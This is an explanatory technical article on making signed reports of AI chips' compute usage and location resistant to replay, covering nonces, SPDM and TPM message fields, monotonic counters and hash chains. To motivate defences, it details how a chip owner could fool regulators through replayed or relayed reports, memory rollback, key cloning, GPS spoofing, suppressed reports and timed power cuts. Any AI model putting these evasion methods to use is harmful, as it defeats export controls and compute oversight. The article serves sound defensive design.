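# Replay-Resistant Attestation of AI Compute Usage and Location

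## What do these reports say, and what does replaying one achieve?

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Some support attestation, in which a device produces signed evidence about itself and another party checks it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100, for example, holds keys that Nvidia fuses into it at the factory and can produce signed evidence of its own state. Regulators, treaty designers and chip makers would also like to use attestation to check how much computation a chip has done and where it is.

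A report is a signed statement about a chip's usage, location or state. The verifier, which may be a regulator, an inspector or the chip maker's server, checks the report. The owner operates the chip and its host computer. A signature shows which key made a report, but not when. The owner can therefore replay an old report, for example by submitting a true report from March again in June, after moving the chip or running it hard for three months.

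Existing rules already depend on both usage and location. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of AI computing. The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari finds that regulators rely on developers' own compute figures, and that export controls include no way to verify who uses a chip after the sale. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a signed count of operations from the chips would help a regulator check a declared training run. A signed location would let an honest owner show cheaply that it still has its chips, and might spare third countries from export bans, since the exporting government could see where the chips ended up. Such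 reports could also reassure rival states. A state that suspects another of breaking a limit has a reason to break it too, and trustworthy evidence weakens that reason. The treaty proposals that Ansari surveys depend on usage meters that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard, whereas software for measuring location needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

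A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in a common version. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore stand in for something long, such as all of a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip).

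A digital signature uses a private key, which the chip keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. To sign a message *m*, the chip hashes it and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature *s*. The verifier then runs Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns "accept" or "reject". It returns "reject" if anyone has altered even one digit of *m*, and nobody without the private key can compute a valid signature for a different message.

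Signature verification does not take the current time as an input, so a signature that passes today will still pass in five years. Certificates often have an expiry date, but that date limits how long a key is valid, which may be years. The verifier cannot use it to determine how old a particular report is.

A public key is only a number, so the verifier also needs evidence that it belongs to a real chip. The chip's maker provides a certificate, which is a statement, signed with the maker's own private key, that the public key belongs to a chip it built. The verifier gets the maker's public key beforehand and uses it to check the certificate, then uses the chip's public key to check the report. This scheme fails if the chip's private key leaks, so O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own key pair internally and that no copy of the private key exist outside it. They also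 recommend that a registry store the public key with a record of who owns the chip.

### Who makes, checks and uses a report

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for attestation in a document known as RFC 9334. Its authors, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, distinguish these roles:

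- The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. Here it is the chip.
- The verifier judges the evidence, using a policy and whatever it knows about the device.
- The relying party acts on the verifier's judgement. An export authority that decides whether an approval still stands would be one.
- The endorser vouches for the device's ability to produce honest evidence. This is usually the maker, and the certificate is its endorsement.

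One organisation can fill several roles. A chip maker could endorse its chips and also run the server that checks them, and a regulator could check reports and act on them. The arrangement works only if the verifier trusts the endorser. That is easy for a government dealing with a domestic manufacturer, but harder for a treaty partner who suspects that manufacturer of serving the other side.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe two ways for the result to reach the relying party. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, which returns a result. In the "passport" model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back, and can store that result and show it to several relying parties. This is convenient, but it gives the owner something to replay besides the evidence. A stored approval may have been true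 when it was signed and since become outdated, so a relying party that accepts it needs to know its age.

### One report, field by field

The IETF published a format for such reports in April 2025 as RFC 9711. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define a report as a set of "claims", each a name with a value, inside a signed envelope. Take an invented case. A company buys an AI chip, and its export approval covers one data centre in Singapore. On 2 March 2026 the chip signs a report with these contents:

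| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_nonce` | a 96-bit random number | Number that the verifier sent with its request |
| `ueid` | chip 4471 | Permanent identifier of this one chip |
| `oemid` | the maker's number | Manufacturer of the hardware |
| `iat` | 2 March 2026, 09:00 UTC | Time at which the chip composed and signed the report |
| `bootcount` | 17 | Number of times the chip has started up |
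| `uptime` | 432,000 seconds | Time since the last start, here five days |
| `location` | 1.35° N, 103.82° E; age 600 seconds | Position, and how old the position fix is |
| maker's own field | 6 × 10²¹ operations | Total computation since manufacture |

In the standard, Lundblade and colleagues define no claim for the last row, the amount of computation, but they allow manufacturers to add their own claims. A regulator that wanted usage reports would have to agree with manufacturers on what the number measures. It would also have to make sure that its own software reads the field, because receivers following the standard ignore claims they do not understand unless an application requires otherwise.

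Several other fields relate to time. The nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier uses once, must contain at least 64 bits of randomness, which makes it impractical to guess. The boot count requires storage that survives a loss of power. In the location field, a device without a working clock may give the age of its position fix in seconds instead of a date. Lundblade and colleagues require every use of the format to include some mechanism for freshness, such as the nonce, but leave the choice to whoever designs the application.

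The format also lets one report contain others. A server with eight AI chips could place eight signed reports inside a ninth to bind them together. Lundblade and colleagues explain that without this binding, an attacker could replace a misbehaving component's report with a good one from another machine.

### The owner as attacker

Much of the work on chip security protects a machine's user against outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that in monitoring, the users themselves may be the attackers, and they have physical possession of the hardware. The owner of the Singapore chip controls the host computer, which starts the chip, gives it work and carries its messages. The owner also controls the network, and so can copy, delay, redirect or discard any of those messages. Finally, the owner controls all storage outside the chip, and can save the contents today and write them back next month.

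The owner is supposed to lack only the private key. As long as it does, it cannot forge a report and can use only those that the chip signs.

Birkholz and colleagues observe that someone with physical possession of a device can mount attacks that a remote party cannot, and that a verifier may therefore choose to trust only devices on its own premises. An export authority does not have that choice, because the chip is in the suspected party's building.

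O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from earlier work by Aarne and others to describe how far owners will go. It runs from owners who spend little and fear discovery, through those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to those who spend heavily and do not care who finds out. Replay should appeal most to owners at the cautious end, because it requires a saved file but no laboratory and leaves the chip untouched. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be impossible to open so long as opening it leaves traces that an inspector can find. That standard is sensible for physical attacks, but resubmitting an old message leaves no mark on the chip, so the means of detecting replay has to be in the messages themselves.

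### What a valid signature lets through

Suppose that on 10 April the owner ships the chip to a country the approval doesn't cover, and on 1 June the regulator asks where the chip is.

The owner's easiest response is to replay an old report, submitting the one from 2 March, with its coordinates in Singapore, as current. The verifier accepts the signature because the key, message and signature are the same as they were in March. The issue time reveals the replay if the chip's clock is accurate and the verifier checks that field. But if the host sets the chip's clock, the owner can move it forward in March, while the chip is still in Singapore, and have the chip sign a report dated 1 June. Including a new nonce in each request prevents this, because the owner could not have known in March which number the regulator would choose in June.

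Replaying old reports can also understate usage. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips in a cluster has performed 1.2 × 10²¹ operations on one training run, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the European threshold. If the owner submits an old report for every chip, from when its count for the run was 0.8 × 10²¹, the total comes to 8 × 10²⁴ and the run appears to be below the threshold. All 10,000 signatures are valid, and each count was correct when the chip signed it.

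*Relay* works even when the verifier uses a new nonce. The regulator sends its challenge to a computer at the approved address in Singapore. That computer forwards the challenge over the internet to the chip abroad, then returns the chip's signed answer. The report is new, and the right chip made it with the right key. The signature doesn't depend on the path the messages took, so the verifier learns only that the chip is running somewhere, but could easily conclude that it is running in Singapore. The verifier can detect the detour only from the extra travel time.

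In a *rollback*, the owner restores the chip's own memory to an earlier state. Suppose the chip keeps its running total and boot count in a memory module on the circuit board. The owner copies the module's contents on 2 March, runs the chip abroad until the end of May, and then writes the old contents back. When the regulator's challenge arrives, the chip reads a total of 6 × 10²¹, adds the new nonce and signs. The verifier receives a newly signed message with a total that is three months old. The signature is valid because the chip did sign the message, but it can't show that the chip's memory was restored from an old copy. The usual remedy is a hardware counter that can only increase.

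*Cloning* breaks the assumption that only one chip holds the private key. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who reads the key, loads it into a second device, and leaves that device where the chip ought to be to answer every challenge. The chip from Singapore can then run abroad while the second device replies from the approved address. The verifier's checks all pass because the nonces are new, the answers are prompt, and the maker's certificate is valid. A signature proves possession of the key, but the verifier relies on the hardware's resistance to extraction to ensure that no other device has it. Overcoming that resistance makes cloning far harder than replay, but one success can serve the owner for as long as the verifier accepts the key.

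Two further attacks concern a series of reports. Suppose the chip signs one every week without waiting for a request. After 10 April the owner can practise *suppression*, discarding every report with foreign coordinates and blaming a faulty connection. Signatures don't prevent this because they protect only the reports that arrive. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer may do the same across a fleet, reporting on some chips and concealing others, which leaves the verifier with honest reports but a false total. How much the owner gains from suppression depends on how the regulator treats missing reports. If a missing report counts as a breach, the owner gains little, but every real network failure puts an honest company under suspicion.

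*Reordering* delivers genuine reports in the wrong order. The owner holds back a report that the chip signed in Singapore in early April, lets through one with foreign coordinates in May, and then delivers the April report. A verifier that goes by order of arrival concludes that the chip went abroad briefly and came home. Each signature covers only its own report, so it can't show which report was signed first. If each report included a number that rose by one every time, the verifier could detect both the missing report and the wrong order.

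### Fresh reports can be false

A report is fresh if it was made recently enough for the decision it informs, and how recent that must be depends on what it reports. Someone can fly a chip to another continent within a day, so yesterday's location report is weak evidence of where the chip is today. Total usage changes more predictably, because a chip that can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second can add no more than about 6 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A week-old total therefore still limits how large the current total can be.

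Even a report that the chip signed this minute may contain old data. Lundblade and colleagues note that a device may take a position fix and hold it for hours or days before it composes a report, so the location field records the fix's age separately from the report's issue time. A verifier that checks only the nonce could accept a new signature on coordinates that are days old. The fix may also be wrong from the start, because attackers can fake GPS signals, as O'Gara and colleagues note. A chip that relies on its GPS receiver will then put a valid signature on a false position.

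The IETF format offers no protection here, as Lundblade and colleagues state. They define what each field means and leave the security of the device to others. They give the example of the permanent identifier, which the standard forbids to change without describing any defence against an attacker who changes it. Birkholz and colleagues make the part of the device that gathers the data responsible for doing so in a way that the part under observation cannot falsify.

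A usage report depends on the meter that supplies its numbers. O'Gara and colleagues compare a small cryptographic module with the performance counters in today's AI chips. The module can guard its key well and sign correctly, but its output is worthless if the numbers it receives are corrupt. The counters, which engineers use to find bugs and tune software, already count arithmetic operations and memory traffic, but the user can reset them. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a usage meter and also the weakest against a determined owner. If a chip took its total from a counter that the owner had just reset, it could answer a new challenge at once, with a valid signature and a genuine certificate, and report almost no computation after a year of continuous work.

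## How does a random challenge prove that a report is new?

The regulator can rule out the report from March by putting a new nonce into its request of 1 June. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), an IETF working draft, describes nonces as the common way to establish freshness in current attestation technology. The method suits AI chips because, as Birkholz and colleagues explain, only the verifier has to keep time, so the chip needs no trustworthy clock.

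### The exchange, step by step

Suppose the regulator challenges chip 4471 at 09:00:00 on 1 June.

1. The verifier draws a random 256-bit nonce *N*. It enters *N* in a list of open challenges, together with the chip's identifier, the purpose of the check, the time and a deadline of 09:00:30.
2. It sends *N*, its own name *V* and the purpose *P* to the owner's host computer, which passes them to the chip.
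3. The chip gathers its readings *C* and puts everything into one message, *M* = (*V*, *P*, *N*, chip identifier, *C*).
4. The chip computes *s* = Sign(private key, *M*), and the host returns *M* and *s*.
5. The verifier runs Verify(public key, *M*, *s*). If the result is "accept", it looks up *N* in its list and checks that the chip, the purpose and the deadline match the entry.
6. The verifier strikes *N* off the list and reads *C*.

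The March report fails at step 5 because its nonce is not on the list. If the owner writes the new nonce into the old report, the signature no longer matches the message. The owner can therefore pass only by having the chip sign a message that contains *N*, which cannot happen before the owner learns *N*.

If the answer arrives at 09:00:04, the verifier knows that something holding the chip's private key made this signature between 09:00:00 and 09:00:04, because the signature had to be made after the nonce was created and before the answer arrived. The verifier reads both times from its own clock.

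Step 6 stops the owner from submitting the same answer twice. The verifier should strike off *N* only after a valid answer or at the deadline. If it also did so after an invalid answer, an outsider could use up challenges by sending junk data.

The exchange dates the signature, but not the readings inside it, which may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues call the resulting date "rough", also because it applies to all the claims together. To limit the age of a reading, the verifier has to add two intervals:

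(time from sending *N* to judging the answer) + (time from taking the reading to signing it) < permitted age

The verifier can measure how long the chip takes to answer, but it has to rely on the chip for the age of the location fix at signing. If the fix was 600 seconds old when the chip signed and the answer took four seconds, the position is 604 seconds old, provided that the chip reported the 600 seconds correctly.

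The exchange also doesn't cover anything that happens after the signature. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence, so the chip could be in transit at 09:01. The nonce doesn't prevent the relay attack either, unless the verifier times the answer closely enough to limit how far away the chip could be.

### The nonce in SPDM and TPM messages

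SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, lets one component of a computer query another, as when a server's management controller queries an AI chip. DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers, defines the protocol in its *SPDM Specification*. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 as part of ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

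A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component with its own keys, found in many PCs and servers. Its signed statement about the machine's state is a "quote". The two protocols place the same elements differently:

| Element | SPDM 1.4.0 | TPM 2.0 quote |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's nonce | `Nonce` in the request, 32 bytes | `qualifyingData` in the command, which the TPM copies into `extraData` |
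| Readings | `MeasurementRecord` | `pcrDigest`, a hash of registers that record the machine's software |
| Marker of the statement's type | the label "measurements signing" | `type`, with a value reserved for quotes |
| Room for the verifier's name and purpose | `Context`, 8 bytes | none of its own, but the caller can hash them together with the nonce |
| Device's own random number | `Nonce` in the response, 32 bytes | none |
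| Device's own time data | no fixed field | `clockInfo`, with a clock and restart counts |

A request for signed measurements in SPDM is 45 bytes long. It has a four-byte header, the 32-byte nonce, one byte that selects the signing key and the eight bytes of context. The device's response also has a field named `Nonce`, but this holds a random number that the device picked. The verifier's nonce is only in the request, so a program that searches for it in the response will not find it.

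The verifier's number still counts, because the device signs a log of the messages in both directions. With ‖ for joining end to end, the log is

*L* = setup messages ‖ request₁ ‖ response₁ ‖ … ‖ requestₙ ‖ responseₙ

and the signature is Sign(private key, *L*, "measurements signing"). The responses enter the log without their signature bytes. The verifier builds the same log from the messages that it sent and received. If the owner returns a response from March, the verifier's log contains June's request while the signature covers March's, and the check fails.

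SPDM normally runs inside one machine, so a distant regulator has to send its nonce through the server's management controller. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* documents a web command that does this for network processors and takes a random 32-byte nonce as a parameter. SPDM messages could also carry a usage total, because DMTF numbers the measurements that a device can return and leaves 1 to 239 for manufacturers to assign.

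A usage total could, however, be out of date, because the protocol allows some devices to return old measurements. During setup, each device declares through a flag named `MEAS_FRESH_CAP` whether it always returns fresh ones. If the flag is 0, the device may return values computed at its last reset, and a requester that wants current values has to reset the device first. Such a chip, if it last restarted in March, could sign June's nonce along with March's total. The setup messages are part of the signed log, so the verifier can see the flag and refuse to rely on the chip.

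A TPM quote is a signed structure that contains the nonce, the register digest, a clock reading and the firmware version, according to Broken by Design's *TPM2 Quote*. But the nonce, which the caller supplies to ensure freshness, is optional, according to manpath.be's *tss2_quote(1)*, the manual for a common command-line tool. A quote without a nonce still has a valid signature, but nothing ties it to a challenge. In SPDM, by contrast, every request for a signature must contain the nonce field, although DMTF says only that the requester "should" fill it with a random value.

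The TPM also signs whatever the caller puts in that field. If the owner's software hashes *N* together with a usage total and submits the hash as qualifying data, the quote shows that the software supplied this total after the regulator sent *N*. It provides no evidence that the total is true, because the TPM did not read the meter.

### How long does the nonce have to be?

If a nonce repeats, the owner can reuse the answer to the earlier challenge. With *n* challenges and nonces of *b* random bits, the expected number of pairs that match is

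*n*(*n* − 1)/2 ÷ 2ᵇ

A chip that reports hourly for ten years answers 24 × 365 × 10 = 87,600 challenges, which make about 3.84 billion pairs.

| Random bits | Possible nonces | Expected repeated pairs in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 0.9 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 256 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |

With 32-bit challenges, the chance of at least one repeat is about 59 per cent. A repeat doesn't help the owner much, because the owner cannot choose when it comes and may have nothing to hide that hour.

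A worse weakness of short nonces is that the owner can collect signed answers in advance if the chip accepts challenges from anyone. Suppose the chip can sign 1,000 answers a second. In the 30 days before it leaves Singapore, the owner could have it sign 2.6 billion different nonces, about 60 per cent of all 32-bit numbers, each with the approved coordinates. At 500 bytes each, the answers would fit on a 1.3-terabyte disk. The owner would then have about a 60 per cent chance of already having the answer to the regulator's challenge. Collecting answers for every 64-bit nonce at the same speed would take nearly 600 million years.

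Lundblade and colleagues' minimum of 64 random bits is therefore adequate against both dangers. The longer nonce adds only 24 bytes to each request, though, so there is little reason to stop at the minimum.

### Mistakes that let old reports back in

These calculations assume that every bit is random. If a regulator used the date as its nonce, or a number that rose by one with each request, no nonce would repeat, but the owner could work out June's nonce in March and have the chip sign it then. A long nonce does not help if its generator is poor. For example, two copies of a verifier's virtual machine started from the same saved state may draw the same "random" numbers. The documentation of OpenBMC, open-source firmware for server management controllers, specifies only that the nonce for an SPDM request be unique, which prevents the reuse of old answers but not the preparation of future ones.

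It also matters who generates the nonce. Intel (2026) describes a mode of Intel Trust Authority, its online verification service, that checks only the AI chip. In this mode, Intel's client software generates the nonce on the customer's side. That is reasonable for customers checking their own machines. For a regulator, a matching nonce would be weak evidence that the report is new, because the suspected party's software chose the nonce and might submit an old report with its old nonce.

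Another mistake is to accept any nonce on the open list, regardless of why the verifier issued it. Suppose one server handles both weekly software checks, which allow a day to answer, and location checks, which allow 30 seconds. On Monday morning, the owner receives a nonce for a software check, has the chip sign a location report containing it, and puts the chip on a plane. When a location challenge arrives that evening, the owner sends the morning's report. The nonce is genuine and still open, so a server that checks only the open list accepts the report. The entry in step 1 prevents this by recording each nonce's chip and purpose. The July version of the IETF working draft *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026) similarly has a device request a nonce for a specific type of evidence.

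The signed message should also state its purpose, so that nobody can pass off one kind of statement as another. Under DMTF's scheme, a device signs with the label "measurements signing" when it returns measurements and "challenge_auth signing" when it proves its identity. Including the verifier's name gives similar protection when several authorities send challenges to the same chip. If an inspectorate passes on a regulator's nonce as its own, the chip's response will name the inspectorate, and the regulator can reject it. This works only if the chip can verify who sent the challenge. An owner who controls the host can write any name into the request, unless the chip requires the verifier to sign its challenges and holds the public key to check them.

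Several chips can share a nonce safely if each signs its own report. Intel's attestation service may cover up to eight AI chips in a batch, and in its sample result the entries have the same nonce but different device identifiers. If the report omitted the identifier and the chips shared a signing key, one chip could produce the reports for the whole batch.

A valid signature may also fail to cover the readings. In the simplest case, a chip signs only the nonce and sends its report separately, so the owner can attach March's report to June's signature. SPDM allows a subtler failure. To save time, a verifier may request several measurements unsigned and ask for a signature only with the last, which then covers the whole log. But DMTF specifies that any other command in between empties the log. If the verifier's software reads the usage total, sends an unrelated command and then makes its signed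 request, the signature is valid but doesn't cover the total, which the host could have altered on the way. DMTF recommends that requesters verify the signature before using measurements, and their software must also keep track of which measurements the signature covers.

The last of these mistakes happens after the check. In the passport model, an export authority may receive a stored approval hours after the verifier signed it. The authority cannot judge the approval's age from the nonce that showed the evidence was fresh, because only the chip and the verifier exchanged it. Intel's sample approval expires 300 seconds after it is issued, which limits the problem for anyone with a reliable clock. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a method that needs no common clock. The relying party sends a second nonce, and the chip signs it along with the time that has passed since it made its evidence.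 The relying party adds the time since it sent that nonce and compares the sum with its limit. The relying party must again trust the chip to measure an interval. In the background-check model, the relying party itself passes the verifier's nonce to the chip, so it knows that both the evidence and the approval are newer than that moment.

### How long should a nonce stay valid?

An answer can be as old as the deadline allows, because the owner can have the chip sign as soon as the nonce arrives and hold the report back until the last moment. This does little harm to usage totals. A chip that performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second can add 3 × 10¹⁷ in five minutes, which is 0.005 per cent of the 6 × 10²¹ that chip 4471 had reported by March. The delay matters more for location, since a deadline of 24 hours would give the owner time to move the chip to another continent before the regulator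 saw the answer.

Very short deadlines can cause honest owners to fail the check. Intel documents such a case in its combined check of a server's processor and AI chips. Intel Trust Authority verifies the processor's evidence itself and forwards the AI chips' evidence to an Nvidia service. If that service is slow, the nonce may expire before Intel can complete the request, and the customer gets no approval even though nothing is wrong with the chip. Intel recommends that customers program their software to retry. It also offers a local verifier that takes over Nvidia's part of the check but still depends on Nvidia for reference values and certificate status.

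A regulator could avoid much of this by recording when the signed answer arrived and checking that time against the deadline. Delays at a second service would then not count against the owner, since the chip had already signed. A retry needs a new nonce, because extending the old one would give the owner more time to obtain the signature. The regulator should also count retries, because an owner whose chip is out of reach might report repeated timeouts while bringing it back.

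### What the method costs

Birkholz and colleagues note that using a nonce instead of a timestamp adds a round trip to fetch the nonce and requires the verifier to remember each nonce for a while. This takes little memory. A million chips that report hourly need about 280 challenges a second. With a 30-second deadline, at most about 8,300 challenges are open at once, and at 100 bytes each they fill less than a megabyte. Coordination is harder if the regulator uses several servers, because they must share a list of open challenges to prevent the owner from submitting one answer to two of them. A server that loses its list in a crash has to reject the answers to all its open challenges and issue new ones.

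The round trip is the greater restriction, because the chip, its host and the verifier must all be reachable within the same short period. Some data centres have no outside connection, and a treaty partner may refuse to let a foreign inspectorate send messages to its chips. A courier could deliver a year's supply of nonces to such a site, but the owner could then have the chip sign all of them on the day they arrived.

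## How do counters reveal old, missing and repeated reports?

A chip that numbers its reports can send them without first receiving a nonce, which helps at sites that outside messages cannot reach. The numbers come from a monotonic counter, a stored number that the hardware only allows to increase. The chip raises the counter by one before each report and signs the new value along with its readings, so the owner cannot renumber a report.

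### The verifier's rule

For each chip, the verifier stores *L*, the number of the last report it accepted. When a report numbered *c* arrives, the verifier first checks the signature. Otherwise an outsider could send a forged report with a huge number, and the verifier would reject every genuine report after it. Then it compares the numbers:

- If *c* = *L* + 1, the verifier accepts the report and raises *L* to *c*.
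- If *c* > *L* + 1, it does the same, but asks the owner for the *c* − *L* − 1 reports in between.
- If *c* ≤ *L*, it rejects the report.

Suppose chip 4471 signs a report every Monday. Its report of 2 March is number 9, and by 6 April the verifier has accepted number 14. If the owner ships the chip abroad on 10 April and then submits the March report again, the verifier rejects it because 9 is not above 14. If the owner instead sends nothing until the chip is back in Singapore on 25 May, that day's report is number 21, and the verifier can tell that reports 15 to 20 are missing.

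On a slow network, a genuine report may arrive after its successor. The verifier can then record it to fill the gap in the counter sequence, as long as it doesn't treat the late report as the chip's current position.

The verifier also has to keep *L* up to date. If it restores its database from a week-old backup, it will accept last week's reports a second time. Two verifiers that do not share their records will each accept the same report once.

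### Linking the reports with hashes

A number gives a report's place in the series, but does not fix the contents of earlier reports. A hash chain does, because each report contains the hash of the one before. Report *n*, with readings *C*ₙ, is

*r*ₙ = (*n*, *h*ₙ₋₁, *C*ₙ), where *h*ₙ = Hash(*r*ₙ) and *h*₀ = 0

Here are five weekly reports from a chip that spent the third week abroad, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

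| Report | Hash of the previous report | Location | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | Singapore | a3f1 |
| 2 | a3f1 | Singapore | 7c20 |
| 3 | 7c20 | abroad | e95b |
| 4 | e95b | Singapore | 18d4 |
| 5 | 18d4 | Singapore | b66e |

If the owner deletes report 3, the verifier compares the hash of report 2, 7c20, with the hash in report 4, e95b, and finds that they don't match. Swapping reports 3 and 4 causes the same mismatch, because report 4 again comes straight after report 2. The verifier could also have detected both changes from the report numbers alone.

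The counter numbers alone would not reveal a substitution. Suppose the owner restores the chip's memory to its state after report 2 and has the chip, now back in Singapore, sign another report 3, with the hash 52aa. Numbers 1 to 5 are all present, and every signature is valid. But report 4 still contains e95b, the hash of the original report 3, so the new report 3 cannot be the one that preceded it. The owner would also need new versions of reports 4 and 5, and could use them only if the verifier had not yet seen any of the original reports 3 to 5.

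The chain also saves storage. A verifier can keep only the hash of report 5 (32 bytes in practice), later ask the owner for the whole series, and detect any alteration in it.

### What a complete series can hide

The verifier cannot tell from the numbers or hashes whether a later report exists. If the chip had gone abroad in the fifth week, the owner could hand over reports 1 to 4 and withhold report 5, and the verifier would still see an unbroken chain.

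Sending the chip a challenge with a nonce reveals a withheld report if the chip uses the same counter for all its reports. If the chip answers with report 6, for example, the verifier knows that it never received report 5. Without a challenge, the verifier sees only that no reports are arriving, and it needs a schedule to tell when that is suspicious.

If the chip signs whenever the host requests it, the owner can also stockpile reports by having it sign a year of weekly reports in one afternoon while it is in Singapore, then releasing one every Monday. The counter values will rise in the right order and the hashes will match. A counter shows the order in which reports were signed but not when, so the verifier still needs a nonce or some evidence of time.

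### Where to keep the counter

All of this assumes that the counter never decreases, which ordinary storage can't guarantee. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields a program even from the operating system. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman explain in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that this protection covers the program only while it runs. Once the power is off, an attacker can replace the program's stored data with an older version without being detected. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the older version is genuine and decrypts correctly.

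*Flash memory* keeps its contents without power, and O'Gara and colleagues consider it a likely place to store counters in AI chips. But flash cells can be erased, so the circuits around them must block any command that would lower the count. Flash inside the chip's package is much safer than a separate module on the circuit board, which the owner can unsolder, copy and rewrite.

*One-time fuses* physically prevent the count from going down, because a burned fuse stays burned. The chip burns one fuse for each step and reads the count by counting the burned fuses. O'Gara and colleagues consider this practical only for events that are rare and few in number, such as licence activations. Ten years of weekly reports would take about 520 fuses, and hourly reports would take 87,600.

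A *replay-protected memory block* is a section of a standard flash storage part. The processor and the storage part share a secret key, which the manufacturer can set only once. Every write must include a code computed with that key and the current value of a counter inside the part, so a recorded write fails if the owner sends it again. Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024) use such a block in *CRISP* to protect cloud programs against rollback. They note that swapping in another part with the same count is detectable, because the original key ties the counter to one device. They also assume that whoever sets the key is trustworthy, so a regulator would want the key set at the factory.

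*NV Indexes*, a book chapter on the TPM, describes 64-bit counters that a TPM can hold in its non-volatile memory. If the owner deletes a counter and creates it again, the TPM starts the new one from the highest value that any of its counters has reached. But the TPM is usually a separate part of the server, so an AI chip that relied on it would need a protected connection to the TPM and a way to recognise its own TPM.

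### Memory that wears out

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) reports that the non-volatile memory in the TPMs of the time was expected to survive about 100,000 writes. At one write a second, it would last about 28 hours (100,000 ÷ 3,600). At one write an hour, it would last about 11 years (100,000 ÷ 8,766). The table adds limits that Hartono and colleagues collected for other counters, including those in SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. The lifetimes in the table are calculated from the limits.

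| Storage | Limit on writes | Time per write | Life at one a second | Life at one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM memory, 2011 | about 100,000 | 34–82 ms | 28 hours | 11 years |
| TPM counter, later figures | 300,000–1.4 million | about 25 ms | 3.5–16 days | 34–160 years |
| SGX counter | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | 12 days | 120 years |
| Replay-protected memory block | 4.3 billion | 20 ms | 136 years | no practical limit |

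The last limit, 2³² − 1, is the highest value the counter can hold, and the memory cells may fail sooner.

Even the weakest of these can handle weekly or hourly reports. Ten years of hourly reports need 87,600 writes, which leaves about 12,000 of the 100,000 for restarts and other events. Wear becomes a problem when a chip signs every second, or when the owner wants the counter to fail. The slowest TPM that Parno and colleagues tested would have worn out its memory in under three hours of writing at full speed. A hostile owner could do this on purpose and then blame a faulty part.

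Manufacturers can limit how often a counter may rise. Parno and colleagues found that one TPM allowed an increment every 3.55 seconds and another every 4.12 seconds, while a third had no apparent limit. A chip whose counter has worn out should stop signing, because the owner could otherwise obtain several reports with the same counter value.

### Reserving numbers in blocks

A chip can write to flash less often by reserving counter numbers in advance. It writes the number 1,000 to flash, then counts from 1 to 1,000 in working memory. Before it uses 1,001, it writes 2,000 to flash. With one write per thousand reports, flash rated for 100,000 writes lasts about three years at one report a second.

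If the power fails after report 437, the chip loses its current count. It reads 1,000, the end of the reserved block, from flash and continues from 1,001. No number is repeated, but 563 are skipped. TPM 2.0 has a counter of this kind, which it keeps in working memory and saves to permanent storage at an orderly shutdown or when the counter's lowest digits overflow. The TPM definitions in the code of iPXE, an open-source program that starts computers over a network, set the maximum count before such an overflow at 255.

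A dishonest owner can use the gaps to hide reports. The owner can suppress reports 438 to 500, cut the power and claim that the chip never used those numbers. The hash chain may not expose this, because the chip usually keeps the latest hash in working memory too. After the restart, the host could give the chip report 437 as the last one, and the chip could not tell that 63 more had followed. Reserving numbers in small blocks limits how many reports the owner can hide with each power cut. For hourly reports it is better not to reserve numbers at all, since the non-volatile memory can withstand one write per report.

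### Power cuts at a chosen moment

Even without blocks, the chip should save the new number before it signs the report. If it signs first, the owner can cut the power before the number is saved and obtain a second report with the same number. Saving first can, at worst, leave a number unused.

O'Gara and colleagues warn designers about power cuts timed by an adversary and describe several ways to handle a count that changes too quickly for flash. The chip can keep the count in working memory and use a capacitor, a small store of electric charge, to copy it to flash as the power fails. Without a capacitor, the chip can save every step or round the count up by a fixed amount each time it starts. As a compromise, they suggest saving the count at regular intervals, such as every hour, and using a capacitor to save the current value if the power fails.

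Rounding up is safe only if the increase covers everything the chip could have counted since the last save. A chip that saves hourly and signs at most one report a minute has to skip at least 60 numbers. It also has to save the rounded value before signing anything, or a second power cut would make it reuse the same numbers. Rounding up a count of operations makes the total too high. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, each start could add as many as 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations that the chip never performed, which is 0.06 per cent of chip 4471's total in March. An honest owner with an unreliable power supply would therefore be recorded as using more compute than they did.

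Saving late has the opposite effect. Hartono and colleagues let a program continue as soon as its data is on the disk, and raise the hardware counter only once for a whole batch of writes, because hardware counters are slow. An attacker can roll back everything in the batch until the counter rises, so the system also lets a program wait for the counter to catch up. An AI chip should wait this way before it releases a report. Otherwise the owner could obtain a signed report and then undo the step that recorded it.

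### What the TPM's restart counts add

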